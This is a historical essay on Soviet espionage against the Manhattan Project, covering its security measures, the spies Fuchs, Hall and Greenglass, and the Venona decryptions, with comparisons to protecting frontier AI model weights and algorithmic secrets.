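# Espionage against nuclear and advanced weapons programs as a precedent for AI secrecy

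## What weapons programs try to keep secret, and what can be stolen

In espionage against a weapons program, a foreign state or someone acting for it secretly gathers knowledge, plans or material that the program's owner wants to keep to itself. The most famous case is the Soviet theft of information from the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Later cases, some proven and some only alleged, concern US warhead laboratories and the makers of stealth aircraft. People worried about the theft of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now look to these cases for guidance.

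What spies could take from the Manhattan Project depended on what an atomic bomb is and what it takes to make one.

### How the bomb works and where the effort went

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments fly apart and release more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If enough suitable material is close together (a critical mass), the splitting multiplies in a chain reaction. None of this was secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history (Gosling, 2010), describes how the physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to a conference in Washington the following month.

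The difficulty lay in producing the material. Uranium atoms come in different weights, called isotopes, and only uranium-235 will sustain the explosive reaction. It makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The project's engineers had to enrich the uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes are chemically identical, the engineers had to separate them by repeatedly exploiting a difference of three neutrons per atom. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, they ended up running three kinds of plant in series. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *The Manhattan Project*, the thermal diffusion plant raised the uranium-235 content from 0.72 to 0.86 percent, the gaseous diffusion plant raised it to 23 percent, and the electromagnetic plant raised it to an average of 84 percent.

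Plutonium, a man-made element, offered another way to build a bomb. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a nuclear reactor, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate plutonium from the used fuel, which is much easier than separating isotopes. The work was still difficult because the fuel was dangerously radioactive and each ton processed at Hanford, Washington, yielded only 225 grams of plutonium.

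The bomb's designers, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, chose a different mechanism for each material. The gun design uses an ordinary explosive to shoot one piece of enriched uranium into another, and the two pieces form a critical mass only when they are together. This does not work with plutonium from a reactor, which contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together, and the bomb fizzles. For plutonium the laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of the metal squeeze it from all sides until it is dense enough to explode. The designers trusted the gun bomb enough to send it to Hiroshima untested. Implosion had hardly any precedent in engineering, so they insisted on a full test in the desert before the attack on Nagasaki.

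Los Alamos is the best-known part of the Manhattan Project, but it accounted for little of the cost. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts its share at 4 percent, compared with 60 percent for Oak Ridge and 20 percent for Hanford. Wellerstein's shares differ by a few percentage points, and he says the supply of fuel is still "a key chokepoint" for nuclear weapons. About two thirds of the money went into building facilities. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, give a peak workforce of 130,000 and a total cost of $2.2 billion by the end of the war, while Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945.

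The design's 4 percent share of the bomb's cost understates its value. Ord divides the work into "insight", sudden progress by very talented people, and "grind", steady progress that money and labor can buy. All the scientific work cost about 8 percent of the total, but very few scientists could do it, and no budget could have added many more before the war ended. Stealing an insight can save a rival far more than the insight cost its owner, while a rival that steals plans for a plant still has to build the plant.

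### Five things a program may hide

A few weeks after Hiroshima, President Truman told his secretary of state that there was no "precious secret" for anyone to steal. In 1950 British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the center of the bomb project and spied for the Soviet Union, and many American politicians concluded that there had been such a secret and that it was gone. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, recounts both episodes. The disagreement is easier to follow if we distinguish the things a program may hide: its existence, the fact that its goal is achievable, the design, the manufacturing methods, and the materials or finished objects.

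**Existence.** Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project didn't know that its goal was an atomic weapon. Shapin cites Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 percent of employees knew before Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, counted seven members of Congress with official knowledge of the bomb, and Truman heard about it only after he became president. The project's leaders also wanted secrecy because they feared that a better-informed Congress might cut off the money. According to Ord, the Soviets still inferred early in the war that Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had stopped appearing in scientific journals.

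**Feasibility.** In 1940 nobody could say whether a bomb would take years or decades, or even the order of magnitude of its cost. Ord compares each government's choice to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and only the winner gets anything, because a state that spent too little would lose its money and have no weapon. On Wellerstein's account, German army officials judged in early 1942 that a bomb was technically possible but too costly, risky and slow for a war they expected to win soon, and they funded a small reactor program instead. Learning that another country has succeeded removes most of the gamble. A country that uses its bomb reveals that success, so the Soviet Union needed no spy to learn of it and expanded its own program immediately after Hiroshima.

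**Design.** A design is a compact set of shapes, dimensions and materials that can be put on paper. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the Soviet Union received the implosion design from two separate spies and copied it for its first bomb. With two sources, the Soviets could check one against the other and guard against planted disinformation. Sometimes spies can help a program with much less than a design. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with uranium spread evenly through the moderator, the substance that slows the neutrons, and had calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium, and the physicists almost immediately found the better arrangement, lumps of uranium in a lattice. German scientists, who got no such hint, had measured the properties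 of graphite wrongly, dismissed it as a moderator, and never learned of their mistake.

**Manufacture.** Winston Churchill agreed with Truman that there was no single secret to the bomb. He told the House of Commons in November 1945 that he thought the Americans should protect "the practical production methods, which they have developed at enormous expense". He doubted that anybody could hand these over as formulas, but he was partly wrong. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists reports on isotope separation from Fuchs and from Ted Hall, another physicist, as well as plant designs for Oak Ridge, and cites an estimate of about 10,000 pages of technical material in all. That many pages can describe machinery and plant layouts in some detail.

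The US government also released a good deal of information itself. Days after Hiroshima, it published the *Smyth Report* (1945), an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves wrote in the foreword that the basic science and the administrative history could be released, but that military security still covered the rest. The book described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production in outline and left out implosion. Groves thought the advanced technical details mattered most, while his critics thought a rival would save the most time by learning the general plan. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who finds the critics "more right than wrong". Soviet managers used the book as a checklist of problems and as a primer for thousands of new engineers. The first printing contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of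 by-products that choke the chain reaction, and censors cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two printings line by line and saw what the Americans had wanted to hide.

**Materials and finished objects.** Ore, metal and machines are bulky, which makes them hard to steal and relatively easy to watch. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study, proposed putting material under international control and letting the knowledge spread, but the proposal failed amid the mistrust of the early Cold War. Spies did steal materials and parts, in very small quantities. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed on 162 micrograms of uranium-235, which was enough to measure in a laboratory but far too little to start a stockpile. The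 device in the desert test held about 13½ pounds of plutonium. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied part of a bomb's triggering mechanism.

Failure to protect one of these things can weaken the protection of another. The Soviet Union had mostly poor uranium ore, and separating enough uranium-235 from it for a gun bomb would have been slow and expensive, but it was good enough for breeding plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, and spies had delivered the implosion design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the loss of the design undercut the Western effort to control the supply of uranium ore. That seems right for the late 1940s, though Ord points out that low-grade uranium is too common for the West to have kept control in the long run.

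### Guarding knowledge

Weapons programs use three main defenses against spies. The first is the security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Governments grant it only after a background investigation, which is meant to keep the wrong people out. The second is compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires, so that a spy who does get in can steal only part of the secret. Groves considered it "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge, women at the electromagnetic plant adjusted dials as readings changed, without knowing that they were making fuel for a weapon. The third is counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, including those with valid clearances and good positions.

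Espionage works best on explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, such as drawings, formulas and code. A program also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A bomb design is largely explicit, but manufacturing the bomb takes a great deal of both kinds of knowledge, so Churchill's remark was not foolish even though the spies had already sent Moscow thousands of pages.

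### From the bomb to AI

The comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project has official backing in the United States. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on trade and security, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. The commissioners wanted multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a Defense Department rating that would give the project national priority. They listed this first among their ten most important recommendations, out of 32 in total, and all twelve members voted for the *2024 Report to Congress* that contains it. The recommendation covers money and priority and does not mention secrecy. But the reasoning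 behind it, that the first state to develop the technology gains a lasting advantage, also gives the other side a reason to steal it. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". By September 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) described the nuclear comparison as "ubiquitous", though Gibbons thinks it is steering policy off course.

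A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, mainly has to protect its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the file of numbers, produced by training, that makes a model work. They are the closest thing the company has to a finished weapon, but a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models. They correspond to the bomb's design and production methods, and like those they can range from one idea that fits in a sentence to years of engineering detail. Existence and feasibility are mostly impossible to hide for a company that sells its models to the public, although it can keep quiet about what its unreleased models can do.

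Whether the older cases are useful to these companies depends on two questions. Can a program keep out a determined state? If not, does that state gain a weapon it could never have built, or one it would have built anyway a few years later?

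## How the Manhattan Project was guarded

The Manhattan Project spent three years trying to keep other states out, but it started with very little protection. In February 1942, when civilian scientists still ran the work, Captain John Lansdale of Army intelligence visited the University of California at Berkeley in civilian clothes, posing as a Cleveland lawyer. Lansdale (1987), in *Military Service*, recalls walking through two open gates to the new cyclotron, a machine for studying atoms, and concluding that he could easily have stolen the blueprints. The construction superintendent told him that the scientists were after a "new explosive". At the faculty club, a man working on isotope separation told him that a pound of uranium-235 could lift all the buildings in San Francisco half a mile high. Lansdale reported to Washington, then returned in uniform and read excerpts from his diary to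 the laboratory's staff.

When General Groves took over the project for the Army that September, he put Lansdale in charge of its security.

### Fences, letters and newspapers

The Army chose Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford partly because they were isolated. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), barbed wire surrounded each site and military police staffed the checkpoints day and night. Lansdale also had the airspace above the sites closed. From late 1943, censors regularly read the mail at Los Alamos. But many of the laboratory's staff went into Santa Fe to shop or spend the weekend, and reading their mail did little to stop anyone who could meet a courier in town.

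Press censorship was voluntary. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, Groves was reluctant because he feared that such a request might do more harm than good. His fear was reasonable, since a foreign physicist would have learned a good deal from the list itself. The project's staff eventually checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

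The worst slip came in March 1944, when a *Cleveland Press* columnist back from a vacation in New Mexico described a "forbidden city" called Los Alamos. He gave its rough size, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and repeated local talk of huge explosions. Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* that Groves stopped the story from spreading and considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. The Axis powers seem to have done nothing with the article. Wellerstein attributes a fair part of the project's secrecy to such luck.

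### Compartmentalization, and the exception at Los Alamos

The project's civilian managers had already compartmentalized the research, and the Army extended the practice to nearly everything. Officers divided up plant blueprints so that no one person could work out the plant's purpose. They forbade suppliers to make and assemble an item in the same place and told plant managers to split raw material orders among several firms. Workers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were producing.

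The rule applied between laboratories too. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory that worked on reactors and plutonium, agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. They could share only information that would benefit the work at both places. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded several subjects, including production reactors and the timetable. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago and talk in person.

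The rule was looser inside Los Alamos. Oppenheimer thought his scientists could not design a bomb without knowing what their colleagues were doing, and Groves reluctantly let them discuss the whole problem among themselves, including at a weekly colloquium. Even so, the physicist Edward Condon left after about a month, complaining that the security policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

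Other scientists thought that compartmentalization had delayed the project. Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, because people in separate compartments had failed to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck, another Chicago scientist, conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting but spoke of a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Groves, however, believed that the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

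The exception at Los Alamos, which allowed free discussion, probably sped up the design of the bomb. It also let spies there, including Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, learn far more than a spy at a plant could. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that Soviet espionage at Los Alamos was the most successful of the war, in terms of how useful the information was. However, the laboratory would have been the best target under any rule, because the bomb was designed there.

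### Clearing people the project could not do without

Army investigators looked more closely at employees whose first background check turned up questionable information or too little of it. Scientists who had recently arrived from Axis-controlled countries were typical cases. But the project was short of trained people and, Groves recalled, "speed of accomplishment was paramount," so its leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what that person could contribute.

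Oppenheimer was the hardest case. He had given money to Communist-supported causes until 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. He had only an interim clearance when Groves made him head of Los Alamos in February 1943. That June Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, the Army's counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Lansdale remembers Pash recommending strongly against clearance. The National Counterintelligence Center quotes a milder proposal from Pash's report, which was to warn Oppenheimer that the government knew about his past and assign him two bodyguards who would also watch him. In July Groves ordered the clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". Lansdale had interviewed Oppenheimer and his wife at length and decided that Oppenheimer was loyal and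 would let nothing endanger his place in scientific history. Lansdale never saw a reason to regret the decision.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats this as the project's most basic weakness. A significant share of the world's best scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union, so strict political screening would have excluded some of the people the project most needed. Political screening was also a crude way to find spies. Before he worked for Groves, Lansdale reviewed Army loyalty investigations and found many of their conclusions "appalling" because the investigators had inferred disloyalty from rumor or very liberal opinions.

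American officers relied on the British government's assurance that it had cleared the British scientists who joined the project. Fuchs, a German refugee and former Communist activist, got in this way. Lansdale's men could do little about a mistake in British vetting, however carefully they investigated Americans.

### Army agents and the FBI

Lansdale at first ran counterintelligence from the Army's intelligence staff in Washington. He picked an officer in each regional command to report directly to him, bypassing that officer's own general. The War Department then decided to give the regional commands control of domestic counterintelligence from January 1944 and to stop keeping central files on suspects. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves complained that under this plan a man under surveillance in New York could move to Baltimore and start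 with "a clean sheet". Groves instead moved Lansdale and a group of hand-picked agents into the project. They began with 25 officers and 137 enlisted men, and later had 148 officers and 161 enlisted men, or about one for every 400 workers at the project's peak.

These agents found Soviet espionage. By February 1943 the Army and the FBI knew that the Soviets were getting information from the Berkeley laboratory. Pash's men wired suspects' telephones to pick up conversation in the room as well as calls, and staffed a switchboard around the clock in the basement of a rented house in Oakland. Lansdale describes one recording in which a young physicist agreed to report on his work to a Communist Party official. The Army didn't prosecute, because it thought a trial would give away more secrets than it could protect. Instead, it had several suspects drafted and sent to isolated posts. Because the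 Army brought no charges, the allegations against the suspects rest largely on the investigators' own files.

The Army and the FBI were hostile to each other. Until September 1942 the FBI was formally responsible for protecting the project against subversion, but according to Lansdale "nobody had bothered to alert the FBI about the project". He later set up a special channel to the bureau and found one of his contacts there extremely helpful, but he was close to contemptuous of the bureau as a whole. He writes that it sent out raw field reports that mixed hearsay with solid information, and that when it disliked an agency's decision, it sent the same reports to that agency's superiors, sometimes as high as the White House. Lansdale was a party to the quarrel, so his account needs some discounting. Even so, the division of labor was clumsy, though it's hard to show that it let any particular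 spy through.

### The caseload and a mistaken conclusion

The Army kept count of its investigations in a secret official history of the project, which the US government finished declassifying in 2014. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the figures:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| General investigations of subversion | more than 1,000 |
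| Classified information reaching unauthorized persons | over 1,500 |
| Suspected espionage | about 100 |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 |

A *New York Times* report, excerpted in Batvinis (2014), *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, presented the last two figures, which were for suspected cases, as 100 confirmed cases of espionage and 200 acts of sabotage. But investigators never definitely traced any sabotage to enemy agents. When somebody drove nails into power cables at Oak Ridge, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. When the first big magnets in the electromagnetic plant failed, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt.

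Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. The Army also relied on patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, partly because compartmentalization prevented it from telling workers why their silence mattered.

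The same history's page on espionage makes a serious misjudgment in crediting the agents' prompt action with having "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, explains that the government left this page out of its release by mistake and declassified it only after someone noticed the gap. Aftergood dates the history to 1944, but the *Times* dates it to December 1945. The later date fits better with case figures that run through 1945 and with the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, which has Groves commissioning the work only in late 1944. If the later date is right, the claim remained in the history even after a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed Alan Nunn May.

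It is easy to see why the Army came to believe this. Its agents had broken up Soviet contacts at Berkeley, and in 1944 they and the FBI had stopped another set at Chicago, though only after a Soviet agent there had obtained considerable technical information. But the Army could learn nothing from its many solved cases about the spies it had missed. Project investigators learned of the spying at Los Alamos, where the worst losses occurred, only in the late summer of 1945.

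### What the system was built to stop

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sets out three aims that Wellerstein identifies behind the project's security. The first was to keep out Axis spies, and the second was to keep out spies from wartime allies, such as the Soviet Union. The third was to keep most of the project's scientists from seeing the whole project, and to keep Congress and the public from learning that it existed. By his account, the project broadly achieved the first and third aims but failed at the second.

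It is hard to credit the guards alone for the success against the Axis, because the project found no evidence that Axis spies had ever tried to get in. Secrecy at home was only partly successful. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, and its leaders had to brief the heads of both parties in Congress to get it. In 1945 Representative Albert Engel, who had heard rumors of waste, insisted on seeing the sites before he approved more money. War Department officials talked him out of objecting on the House floor by promising him a visit. Lansdale also persuaded the Justice Department to drop an antitrust investigation of DuPont, a main contractor, and retrieved secret reports that President Roosevelt had been sending to a Supreme Court justice. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's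 view that the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington.

Lansdale writes that intelligence officers regarded Russia as an enemy from the beginning, and the wiretaps in Oakland support his account. The *Times* report therefore goes too far in calling the government's failure to see the Soviet threat a "huge blind spot". But the officers concentrated on American Communists and their contacts around known trouble spots, and Groves later told Congress that his security apparatus had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions rather than root out disloyalty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that the effort to avoid political oversight left less energy for catching Soviet spies. That may be so, although more agents at Los Alamos would not have corrected the British decision to clear Fuchs.

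The Manhattan Project was very strict with strangers, journalists and production workers, and its measures worked well against outsiders who wanted to get in and employees who talked too much. It was far more lenient with scientists it could not replace, so the phrase "wartime-grade security" is misleading if it suggests equal protection against everyone. A German agent with no job at Los Alamos would have faced fences, armed guards and censored mail, while a physicist who worked there could learn how the bomb fitted together at the colloquium and go to Santa Fe at the weekend.

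## The Soviet spies in the atomic bomb project

Soviet intelligence learned about the atomic bomb from a source in London before it had any source in the Manhattan Project. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant and secret Communist, saw an official report that a uranium bomb was feasible and passed it to Moscow. Cairncross insisted until his death in 1995 that he had given away nothing important, but according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Soviet files released a few years later identified him as the source.

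The GRU, or Soviet military intelligence, and a rival civilian service later known as the KGB collected the intelligence. Both had stations inside Soviet consulates, embassies and trade offices, where their officers posed as diplomats or trade officials. Benson and Warner explain in *Venona* (1996) that the stations sent urgent messages to Moscow as coded telegrams over commercial lines. They sent bulky reports by diplomatic pouch, the sealed mail of an embassy.

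Moscow began by choosing its own targets. In 1942 it sent the KGB's New York station the names of leading American scientists, some of which it had from Cairncross, with orders to recruit them. In the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, recorded in 2017, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the station failed with every one of them. KGB officers pursued Oppenheimer until 1945 and he kept turning them away. In 1943 they lost interest in a volunteer, the physicist Boris Podolsky, who had written a famous paper with Einstein. He wanted a post in the Soviet Union, which had plenty of theorists, and the KGB wanted somebody inside the project. It also spent years courting Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University and later Chicago, without knowing that he was already working for the GRU. (Haynes treats Hiskey's spying as fact, but nobody proved it in court.)

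The KGB's luck changed in 1944. Its two most important sources that year, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had both offered their services.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to England in 1933. A Soviet file quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his recruitment to August 1941, soon after he started on British bomb research, while Britain's National Archives catalogue gives 1942 as the year he volunteered. His early contact was Ursula Beurton, another German Communist. She recalled that two minutes would have been enough to hand over papers, but they usually took a short walk because parting at once would have looked suspicious.

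In late 1943 the British sent Fuchs to New York to work on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium isotopes. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, says he was one of only three Britons with complete access to that work at Columbia. The GRU handed him over to the KGB with instructions for the first meeting. Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and his contact was to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers thought these signals were ridiculous, but they worked.

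Fuchs's courier, the man with the gloves, was Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had been carrying stolen industrial secrets since 1935. A courier was useful because security officers watched both weapons scientists and Soviet officials, and a meeting between them would have stood out. Gold took what Fuchs gave him to a Soviet official in New York (from 1944, the vice consul Anatoli Yakovlev), whose station forwarded it to Moscow.

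In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and the KGB lost contact with him for several months. Gold, who was overworked, had missed some meetings, Fuchs had then missed others, and Fuchs knew nobody he could contact in New Mexico. The two men resumed contact when Fuchs visited his sister. In June 1945 Fuchs drove his own car to Santa Fe, picked up Gold, and gave him the plans for the plutonium bomb from his briefcase on the Castillo Street Bridge. Gold carried the plans to New York, and from there they went to the Soviet Union by diplomatic pouch, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*.

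Fuchs hardly needed to steal anything, because he could write down what he knew. In his confession, an extract of which appears in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he mainly passed on the results of his own work at first. He considered disclosing the principle of the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done". He went on spying after he returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center. He says he began to withhold some information at Harwell and last handed some over in February or March 1949. Haynes thinks Fuchs played down this period, which he had reason to do because he was confessing to the British.

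### Theodore Hall

Hall was a physics prodigy whom the project hired from Harvard at 18. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944 without knowing what the laboratory was for. That October he went to New York on leave, and he and his former roommate Saville Sax set out to find a Soviet agent. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* recounts that each of them found one and both agents were skeptical until Hall showed them what he had. When one contact, Sergei Kurnakov, asked whether the Americans were building flying bombs like the German ones, Hall replied, "No, it's much worse," according to Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*.

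Hall had written a report on Los Alamos that named the key people and what each was working on. In December 1944 he delivered an update on the plutonium bomb, which was probably the first atomic secret to leave the laboratory, according to Smithsonian magazine. If so, Hall passed secrets from Los Alamos before Fuchs, who was then out of touch with Gold. Hall worked on implosion experiments, so he, like Fuchs, could report on the design from his own work.

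Sax was the first courier, and he and Hall arranged their meeting times with coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. In August 1945 Lona Cohen, an American Communist, took over. She met Hall in Albuquerque and hid his papers under the tissues in a tissue box. At her train, she found agents searching passengers. She pretended to have lost her ticket, and in the confusion the police handed her the box. The story may have been embellished, but Cohen did get the papers to New York.

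### The other sources

**David Greenglass** was an Army machinist at Los Alamos who made molds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a large industrial spy ring, recognized from KGB briefings that a secret project in New Mexico must be the atomic bomb project. Rosenberg could not go there because Army counterintelligence had identified him as a Communist. He and his wife Ethel instead recruited Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who could visit her husband without attracting attention. Greenglass testified that he had supplied sketches, written descriptions, a diagram of the bomb and a list of possible recruits. He confessed, and decrypted Soviet telegrams support the main facts.

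**Russell McNutt**, a civil engineer, was the KGB's first active American source on the bomb. Rosenberg urged him to find a job at Kellex, the contractor that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and McNutt passed on plant designs. Kellex and the KGB both wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York. The evidence is good but comes from the Soviet side, mainly from notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took from the KGB's archive in the 1990s.

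Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, met a Soviet officer in Montreal shortly before the war ended. He gave the officer uranium-235 and a sample of uranium-233, and wrote a report on what he knew about atomic energy. He had visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building the Hanford reactors. The case against him is as solid as the one against Fuchs. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with incriminating papers, and May confessed.

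**George Koval** was the only one of these spies the Soviets had trained and sent to the United States. He was born in America to Communist parents who moved the family to Siberia in the early 1930s. The GRU recruited him in Moscow, where he had studied engineering, and he returned to America under his own name. The US Army then drafted him and assigned him to the Manhattan Project, which Haynes attributes to "sheer luck". He worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Ohio. He almost certainly spied, but what he passed on is much less clear because very little has come out of the GRU's archives.

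**Oscar Seborer**, an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering, worked at Oak Ridge and reached Los Alamos in December 1944. In *Oscar Seborer*, Carr (2020) shows from laboratory records that Seborer belonged to a group building the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had passed on Seborer's material, told a friend, who was an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb".

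Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, match this with entries in Vassiliev's notes about a Los Alamos source with the cover name Godsend, one of three brothers. The match is convincing. But according to a 1947 KGB message in the same notes, the brothers' group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest, on only circumstantial evidence, that Seborer had earlier reported to the GRU. *The New York Times* concluded in 2020 that he probably knew more of the bomb's secrets than the other spies at Los Alamos. Carr disagrees and thinks Seborer's access was worth about as much as Greenglass's. Carr is more persuasive, because Seborer knew one circuit well, which is much less than knowing the whole bomb.

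**Melita Norwood** was a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association in London, which did metallurgical work for the British bomb project. She passed papers from its files to the KGB. The evidence is her own admission and notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, brought to Britain when he defected in 1992. Historians disagree about how much the papers mattered.

Together the spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material, by the count of Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, but very few physical samples.

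### Motives and separate networks

Nearly all of these people were Communists before they became spies. Fuchs said that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for his secret work, and called the result a "controlled schizophrenia". According to Vassiliev's notes, Hall said in 1944 that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing" and that it should not have to face blackmail at the peace conference. After his exposure in 1995, Hall said that he had wanted to prevent a dangerous American monopoly. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, suspects that Hall in old age made the motives of his arrogant 19-year-old self sound better than they were. Perhaps he did, but his remarks from 1944 already express a worry about the balance of power.

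Money played a small part. Gold told the FBI that he had given Greenglass about $500. Fuchs later accepted some money and told a KGB contact that he did so to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payments to bind its sources. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that a paid spy also finds it harder to stop or confess. Gold refused large sums. Wellerstein describes him as desperate for approval, which made him a tireless courier but proved disastrous for the Soviets when he later wanted the FBI's agents to like him.

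Until the early 1940s, the KGB avoided recruiting American Communists as sources because it expected the FBI to suspect them first. This was sensible, but Communists were also the most likely to volunteer, and they often had relatives who would help. Fuchs's sister helped him meet Gold, Greenglass's wife brought him the KGB's first request, and Seborer's brothers belonged to his network.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about one another, so Moscow had independent accounts from a senior theorist, a junior experimenter and a machinist. The separation also protected them, since a spy under interrogation could not name the others. The KGB broke its rule of keeping them separate in June 1945, when it had nobody else to send to Greenglass and told Gold to visit him in Albuquerque on the same trip as the meeting with Fuchs.

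### How Venona exposed Fuchs

The evidence against Fuchs came from telegrams that the KGB's New York station sent in 1944. The US Army copied them at the time but could not yet read them.

Venona, the project to decrypt the Soviet messages, began in February 1943. Soviet clerks encrypted each message twice, first replacing words with groups of digits from a codebook, then adding random digits from a one-time pad, whose pages were meant to be used only once. If the clerks never repeat a page, nobody can break the cipher, but the Soviets had printed some pages twice. Suppose two coded messages, A and B, share the same random digits, K. An eavesdropper who has A + K and B + K can subtract one from the other to get A − B. This removes the random digits, so an analyst can begin to guess the words behind the two messages.

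Decrypting the KGB's messages took years. *Venona Story*, published by the NSA, which inherited the project, records a first break into the cipher in late 1944. The linguist Meredith Gardner then had to reconstruct the codebook. On 20 December 1946 he broke into a two-year-old message listing leading scientists of the Manhattan Project. The Army told the FBI about the work in 1947, and from October 1948 an FBI agent, Robert Lamphere, worked with Gardner on the cover names.

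Messages from June to November 1944 described a scientist whom the KGB called Rest and later Charles. Very few senior scientists had worked on diffusion in New York and then moved to Los Alamos, and by August 1949 the FBI and British intelligence had concluded that he was Fuchs. The British security service, MI5, could not produce the telegrams in court without revealing Venona. Its interrogator, James Skardon, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain of his guilt, without explaining why, and let him think that he might keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs gave his statement on 27 January 1950. According to the National Archives' catalogue, his conviction rested on that confession alone.

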